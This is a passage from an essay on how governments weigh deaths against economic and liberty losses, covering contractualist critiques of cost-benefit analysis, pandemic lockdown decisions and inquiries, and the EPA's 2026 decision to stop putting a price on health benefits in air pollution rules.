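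Scanlon has no general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a few larger ones. He also thinks whether a loss counts depends on more than its size. If the viewers had paid a cable company for uninterrupted football, they would have a claim against it that strangers wouldn't have. That claim would matter when the company scheduled maintenance, but not when it was deciding whether to interrupt the match to help Jones, who was in agony.

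### Bognar's case against contractualism

Bognar (2024) argues in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods* that contractualism can't replace cost-benefit analysis. In his main example, a mild policy exposes old people to a risk of losing 5 units of wellbeing through death. A strict policy exposes a larger number of young people to a similar risk of losing 0.1 units a year for 49 years, because they miss school and become isolated. Each yearly loss seems too small to weigh against a death, but the losses add up to 4.9 units per person, almost as much as an old person could lose.

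If contractualists ignore the yearly losses, they impose a burden on many people to spare fewer people a barely larger one. Adding up the losses would avoid this, but it would also let small harms outweigh deaths, which is what contractualists object to in cost-benefit analysis.

Contractualists can add up the losses within one person's life without giving up their main idea, so a young person's complaint is about losing 4.9 units, not 0.1. This is different from adding up the annoyance of a million coffee drinkers. But Bognar's example shows that contractualists can't dismiss a harm just because each instance of it is minor, so a lifetime without one's favourite coffee might matter too.

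He also considers the reply that the government could choose the strict policy and compensate the young later. He thinks anyone who gives this reply concedes that small losses matter. That is true, but a loss can be a reason to compensate someone without being a reason to let someone else die.

Bognar also objects to starting from a strict lockdown, because everyone can catch and spread a cold, so kindergartens would have to stay closed permanently. John and Curran could answer that people would contract out at once, since the risk of a cold gives others only a weak complaint. Bognar thinks John and Curran would then, in effect, be adding up costs and benefits. That doesn't follow, because comparing individual complaints can give a different result from adding them up, as it did in the care-home example.

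The starting point matters when the evidence is poor. If nobody knows how dangerous reopening schools would be, a planner who starts from lockdown keeps them closed, while one who starts from liberty opens them. Bognar prefers to start from liberty. He would use cost-benefit analysis to find the most promising policies, then use other principles to choose between them.

### When neither policy is better

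Limited aggregation still puts deaths and serious economic losses on a common scale. Some philosophers think no such scale may exist. In that case, two policies can be incommensurable, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose a minister compares partial closures, which would lead to 8,000 deaths and $20 billion of lost output, with a prompt lockdown, which would lead to 3,000 deaths and $45 billion of lost output. She thinks neither is better. If she considered them exactly equal, she would prefer lockdown once it cost $1 million less. If she still thinks neither is better after that change, she doesn't consider them equal. No single λ can represent her view, because the two policies tie only at $5 million per death, and at that rate even a tiny saving would break the tie.

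One reply is that one policy is better, or the two are equal, and the minister just doesn't know which. Another is that "better" is vague, so there may be no definite answer in close cases. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. People also point out that the minister has to choose, and that her choice will imply a rate of exchange between deaths and economic losses. But she can choose a policy without thinking it is better, as many people do when they choose a career.

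Deaths and money can't be incommensurable in every case, since almost everyone would agree that the government should spend $1,000 to prevent 5,000 deaths. More plausibly, there is a range of reasonable rates for trading one against the other, and no fact about which of them is right.

A planner can still narrow the options with a range, such as $2 million to $10 million per death. Late lockdown is never best, and advice alone is best only below $1.25 million, so she can rule out both. She can defend either partial closures or prompt lockdown. Scanlon's theory doesn't need a common scale either. He says it requires only a partial ordering, with yes-or-no answers about whether a reason is sufficient to reject a principle.

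Not knowing the right rate has different practical consequences from there being no right rate. If the planner thinks the right rate is equally likely to be $2 million or $10 million, she can use the average, $6 million, which favours prompt lockdown. If no rate in the range is right, she has no reason to average the rates.

A government that treats both remaining policies as acceptable can still make a mistake by switching between them. Suppose it plans a prompt lockdown, changes to partial closures, and later changes back, when the delayed lockdown would lead to 3,500 deaths and $47 billion of lost output. Compared with partial closures, the delayed lockdown costs $6 million per death prevented, which is within the range. Each switch seems acceptable, but the government ends up with 500 more deaths and $2 billion more in lost output than under its original plan. It can avoid this by comparing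 the new plan with the one it gave up, or by keeping its first choice unless new evidence appears.

### Liberty and dignity as limits

Bognar doubts that anyone can put a price on liberty that could be added to health and economic losses. In 2020, Melbourne banned residents from travelling more than five kilometres from home and from exercising outdoors for more than an hour a day. Economic losses reflect only part of what was bad about these restrictions. He therefore suggests a presumption in favour of liberty, under which the government should choose a mild policy over a strict one even if the mild policy's total loss is slightly higher.

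This presumption can have large consequences. In the earlier example with the U-shaped total, it would favour r = 0.25 over r = 0.75, even though the total loss is the same at €4 million per death and r = 0.75 has 50,000 fewer deaths.

Constitutional law can treat some rights as absolute limits and others as something to weigh. Germany's constitution makes human dignity inviolable. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects, even though more people might die on the ground and the passengers probably had only a short time to live.

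Freedom of movement has weaker protection. The court asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it can help achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work equally well, and whether the burden is proportionate to the benefit. In November 2021, it used this test to uphold night-time curfews and limits on private meetings from earlier that year. The question about milder measures resembles removing dominated policies, with the loss of liberty counted as an additional loss. The last question involves weighing, but the court can answer it without stating an exchange rate.

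A measure from the Great Plague of London in 1665 can show how a limit differs from a very large weight. The authorities confined contacts of the sick to their homes for forty days. Bognar quotes an anonymous pamphlet of that year that calls the confined people "little better then Murther'd". If the invented country could seal the homes of infected people and their contacts, and the result was 2,000 deaths and $12 billion of lost output, this policy would have by far the lowest total loss at $3 million per death.

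| | Original disease | Disease ten times as deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss with sealed homes | $18bn | $72bn |
| Lowest total among the other policies | $44bn (partial closures) | $135bn (prompt lockdown) |
| Penalty needed to rule out sealing | More than $26bn | More than $63bn |

A planner who adds a $50 billion penalty for sealing homes would reject sealing for the original disease but use it for the deadlier one. If she instead treated the ban on sealing homes as a limit, she would reject sealing in both cases, even though 10,000 more people would die from the deadlier disease. Some people would see this refusal as the purpose of having rights, while others would see the additional deaths as a reason to allow exceptions in a catastrophe.

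Even an enormous penalty works differently from a limit on what the government may order. Suppose the penalty is $100 trillion, and any policy that involves the police carries a 1 in 1,000 risk that an officer illegally seals a home. The expected penalty is $100 billion, enough to rule out policies that would save thousands of lives. The limit wouldn't rule out those policies, because the officer would be breaking the rules.

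A penalty and a limit also differ when breaking a rule once would prevent others from breaking it later. If each sealed home carries a penalty, the planner would seal 100 homes today to stop a panicking local authority from sealing 1,000 next month. Under a limit, she may not seal the 100, though she can still try to stop the local authority in other ways.

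## Who should choose the weights, and must they be stated?

A government that weighs deaths against economic losses needs someone to decide how much economic loss to accept to prevent a death. Economists can estimate what people pay for safety, but their research can't show that a government ought to use that figure for a lockdown. In practice, a modeller often makes that decision by entering a number into a program.

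### One measure or several

Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, argued during the pandemic that the UK had focused too much on short-term deaths and neglected long-term health, including mental health, and young people's economic prospects. He wanted analysts to count every effect of a policy in one unit, so that none would be left out.

The LSE philosopher Johanna Thoma, in a reply to Dolan, describes his proposal that analysts add up the years of life a policy gains or loses, adjust them for how good people say their experiences are, and give extra weight to gains for the worst off. Dolan calls the unit a WELLBY. The UK Treasury uses the same name, but its version measures life satisfaction rather than experiences.

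Thoma objects that some losses would still not be counted. People may think that education or time with family is good for them whether or not they enjoy it, and may value freedom for its own sake. Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't solve this, because it applies only to wellbeing. Someone who cares about unequal incomes or opportunities has no way to include that concern.

In one of Thoma's examples, one policy gives ten million people each an extra 0.002% risk of losing 30 WELLBYs, and another gives a thousand people each an extra 10% risk of the same loss. The expected losses are 6,000 and 3,000 WELLBYs, so a plain total favours the second policy. Thoma sees an intuitive case for the first, because nobody bears a large risk. Whether the analyst's total reflects this depends on the choice between the ex ante and ex post approaches described earlier. A minister who receives only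 the total won't know that the analyst made that choice.

Thoma also thinks this is bad for democracy. If social scientists base a recommendation on one measure and don't explain the moral choices behind it, officials will find it hard to reject because it carries the authority of expertise. She wants elected officials to settle conflicts of values in a way the public can examine, and they need several measures to do that.

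The best reply on Dolan's behalf is that a minister who receives separate figures for deaths, lost schooling, unemployment and mental health still has to weigh them to choose a policy. She will do it in her head, so nobody will know how much each figure counted. She could choose first and then quote whichever figure supports her choice. She may also focus on the most vivid figure and neglect the others, which is roughly what Dolan thinks happened with deaths in 2020.

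The best reply on Thoma's behalf is that a single measure is less precise than it looks. The analyst has to choose the level of life satisfaction that counts as no better than death, and in the earlier example of a three-month lockdown, changing that level raised the equivalent number of deaths by 40%.

Thoma accepts that a single measure makes sense for people who share the values behind it and can see what goes into it, but she objects to giving officials only one. Analysts could therefore calculate Dolan's total alongside other measures and report whether the same policy comes first each time. In the American model with forty groups described earlier, the tightest lockdown was best under almost every rule. With a result like that, officials can act without settling the dispute about measures. When the best policy changes with the rule, the minister at least learns which moral question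 her decision depends on.

### Three ways to divide the work

Once the model exists, the fastest arrangement is for analysts to recommend one policy under stated weights. For the invented country with four policies, they would report that partial closures have the lowest total loss if each death is counted as a $3 million loss. Anyone who disagrees with the $3 million can redo the calculation. But the minister can say she followed the experts, and the experts can say they only applied a weight, so no elected official has to defend the $3 million.

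Ministers could approve the weights before a pandemic begins. In *Determining optimal interventions during pandemics*, the epidemiologist Mike Tildesley (2022) argues that modellers can't identify a best policy until someone defines the objective. If policymakers want only to minimise direct harm to health, the best policy in the model will generally be severe control. If they also care about jobs, schools and mental health, someone has to decide how much weight to give harm to each. He wants this done now, as part of planning for future pandemics.

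Analysts can instead show the results for many weights and leave the choice to officials. Of the four policies, advice only is best when the weight is below $1.25 million per death, partial closures are best from there up to $5 million, and prompt lockdown is best above that. Officials then have to answer a moral question rather than a technical one. They can also see whether a small change in the weight would shift the best choice from a mild policy to a strict one.

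The results get harder to read as the model includes more kinds of loss. If it has separate weights for deaths, schooling and mental health, and analysts try five values of each, they have 125 sets of results. Choosing which to show gives them back some of the influence they were supposed to hand over. The minister may also look for a weight that justifies the policy she already wanted. She is most accountable if she has to publish the weight with her decision, because people can then ask whether she uses the same one for road safety or cancer drugs.

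Citizens could also help to set the weights. A survey can be quick, and researchers ran the Dutch choice experiment described earlier during a lockdown. A citizens' assembly, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it, usually takes months. Thoma warns that democratic input would be a big undertaking, because it would have to cover every contested assumption, not only the value of a death. She also doubts that the result would look like Dolan's total, since many people reject the idea that small burdens on many can outweigh a large burden on one person.

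Citizens may not give a clear answer either. The choices of the three groups in the Dutch survey implied very different values per death, and an average would hide that disagreement. Public involvement can make the weights more legitimate, but voters can't remove the members of an assembly, and a minister could blame the assembly for an unpopular lockdown.

A government can combine these arrangements. Between epidemics, it could ask a citizens' assembly to propose a range of acceptable values, which parliament would then debate and adopt. In an emergency, analysts would report which policies are best within that range, and the minister would choose among them or explain publicly why she had gone outside it. The slow deliberation would be finished before the disease arrived. The range might still fit badly, for example if the assembly had imagined a disease like Covid-19 and the next one mostly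 killed children.

### What the pandemic inquiries found

In 2020, the UK government had the problem Tildesley describes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decision-making found that the government had not clearly stated its objectives to SAGE, the group of scientists that advised it, and that this limited how useful their advice could be.

Health and economic advice also reached ministers by different routes. The government began publishing SAGE's papers in spring 2020, but much of the Treasury's analysis stayed private. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that he couldn't tell what the economic advice was based on. He also said that nobody had consulted him before the Treasury announced Eat Out to Help Out, which subsidised restaurant meals in August 2020. So ministers had advice on both kinds of loss, but no shared analysis in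 which scientists and economists could question each other's work.

The inquiry's best-known conclusion, however, is that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. It also found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. If so, acting earlier could have reduced both health and economic losses, and better weights would not have been the main remedy.

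New Zealand's elimination strategy kept Covid-19 deaths very low. In its first report, published in November 2024, the country's Royal Commission on Covid-19 credited the strategy with protecting people early in the pandemic. But its first lesson for future pandemics was that governments should look after all aspects of people's lives, including livelihoods, education and social connections as well as health. Ministers could agree with this lesson and still disagree about how much unemployment to accept for each death prevented.

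An instruction to balance health and the economy leaves much of the decision open if it doesn't state the weights. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (January 2026), Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan had a language model play the mayor of a city of one million and set business restrictions each week. They told it to balance public health with economic stability, and to keep the city open unless case numbers "clearly justify" restrictions. When they added a paragraph explaining how epidemics spread, infections over the year fell by about a third, although the instruction about balance had not changed. They gave the model no exchange rate between health and economic losses, so its decisions can't be checked against one.

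### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

The US EPA has done the opposite of what Tildesley advises and withdrawn a weight it used to state. In January 2026 it issued new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, which are used in power plants, the oil and gas industry and data centres. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, and the agency accepts that fine particles can cause early death.

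EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gives dollar figures for the effects on turbine owners but not for the effects on people's health. Stricter limits on some turbines cost $19.4 million, while looser limits on some large, efficient ones save between $53 million and $106 million, mostly in fuel, for a net saving of between $34 million and $87 million. The agency's analysts had estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million for the version of the rule proposed in 2024, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. That estimate doesn't apply to the final rule because the limits are different, but the omitted health benefits could easily be larger than the savings.

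The agency argues that its old figures made the public too confident about the science. It often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although a ton does more harm near a city than far from one. It also says the effects of pollution become more uncertain as the air gets cleaner, and it wants to study whether to treat harm below the national air quality standards separately. Until it trusts its models, it will report tons of emissions and leave out the dollar value of the health benefits.

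The point about averages is a good one. But Resources for the Future replies in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency had published ranges and tested its assumptions for decades, and that panels of outside scientists had repeatedly supported its methods. The group adds that the national standards are policy decisions, and that most evidence points to some harm below them. It also notes that compliance costs are uncertain, partly because companies may find cheaper ways to comply, yet the agency still puts a dollar figure on them.

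An uncertain number can still be worth including. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and its health benefits are between $300 million and $900 million. The estimate is very imprecise, but the rule is worth its cost at every point in the range. If the range started at $50 million instead, the rule might not be worth its cost, and officials would want to know that too. Publishing a range would have addressed the agency's worry about false precision and kept the information.

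### Is an unpriced benefit worth nothing?

The agency denies that it has stopped valuing health. Its spokesperson told Axios that it will resume pricing health benefits once its models meet "rigorous" standards, and Newsday reports that it still recognises "clear and well-documented benefits" from reducing both pollutants. Critics say that leaving these benefits unpriced amounts to ignoring them. When the agency repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February 2026, Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Rule Places No Value on Americans’ Health and Well-Being* said of harms such as disease and death that the agency was "effectively assigning them no value".

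Leaving a benefit unpriced is different from giving it zero weight. If health had zero weight, officials would always choose the cheapest rule, however many people died. When health simply has no stated price, they can't combine the economic and health effects into one total, but they can compare the dollar cost with the change in pollution and may still decide that cleaner air is worth the money.

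By this test, the agency gave health some weight in the turbine rule, because an agency that cared only about costs would not have imposed stricter limits costing $19.4 million. This inference is weak because the Clean Air Act requires the agency to base its limits on the best proven way of reducing emissions, taking cost into account. The agency may therefore have been following the law rather than its own view of what health is worth.

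Mercury from power plants is a clearer example. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares two decisions by the same agency under different presidents. In 2024 the agency tightened its limits on mercury and other toxic metals, at an estimated cost of $790 million. It valued the benefits of less ozone and fine particles at $260 million and the climate benefits at $130 million, for a total $400 million below the cost. It put no price on the reduction in mercury, but described the benefits as significant, especially for people who eat fish. If the agency had needed the benefits to exceed the costs, it would have had to value the unpriced benefits at more than $400 million.

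In February 2026 the agency reversed the decision. It counted $670 million in savings for power plants and put no price on the harm to health or the climate, although it expected mercury emissions to be 23% higher in 2030. It argued that the remaining cancer risk was so low that only cheap controls were necessary. The agency did not put a price on the benefits of reducing mercury in either year, but it seems to have given them much more weight in 2024. Without a price, it is hard to say how much more, or to hold either set of officials to a consistent standard.

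Stating a weight can weaken the case for a regulation as well as strengthen it. The 2026 analysis left out prices for health and climate effects, but restoring them would not have settled whether the repeal was justified. With the 2024 estimates added, the repeal still comes out roughly $280 million ahead, before counting the effects of mercury.

Whether repealing the greenhouse gas limits on power plants shows a net gain or a net loss depends on the price put on health. The EPA's June 2025 analysis of its repeal plan still included health and showed a net loss of $110 billion. According to The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on U.S. EPA's Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2025), this was because $130 billion in lost health benefits outweighed the savings. Without the health benefits, the same figures would show a gain of about $20 billion. The institute, a think tank in Ohio,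 calls the conclusion flawed because it assumes that power plants would have fully complied with limits the agency considers unachievable. This objection concerns H rather than λ, and the institute could raise it only because the agency had published its calculation.

Politicians also tend to leave out unpriced benefits when they quote the results. Officials have claimed that ending the greenhouse gas limits for vehicles saves Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, points out that this figure includes none of the benefits of the limits, and that by one of the agency's own calculations, scrapping them could cost billions. Speaking about the turbine rule, the law professor Richard Revesz told the broadcaster NPR that benefits are easier to ignore when they have no dollar figure.

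The agency could estimate how many lives each rule would save without putting a price on health, and readers could then apply their own λ. The turbine analysis gives only tons of pollution, so readers would also have to work out how many deaths each ton causes, which requires the agency's expertise.

It isn't clear that American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to put a price on health benefits. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency has to consider both costs and benefits, but that courts have not said how. He added that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to price both.

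On 16 March 2026, six health and environmental groups asked a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the turbine rule. NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life* says the groups object to the rule's weak limits and to the EPA's refusal to count health benefits. The oil and gas industry is also challenging the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026).

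Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress in May that his staff were working on a more precise way to price health benefits, one that its science advisory board would support. The agency repealed the greenhouse gas limits for power plants in September. In November, Resources for the Future estimated that the vehicle and power plant rollbacks, including some that the agency had only proposed, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050.
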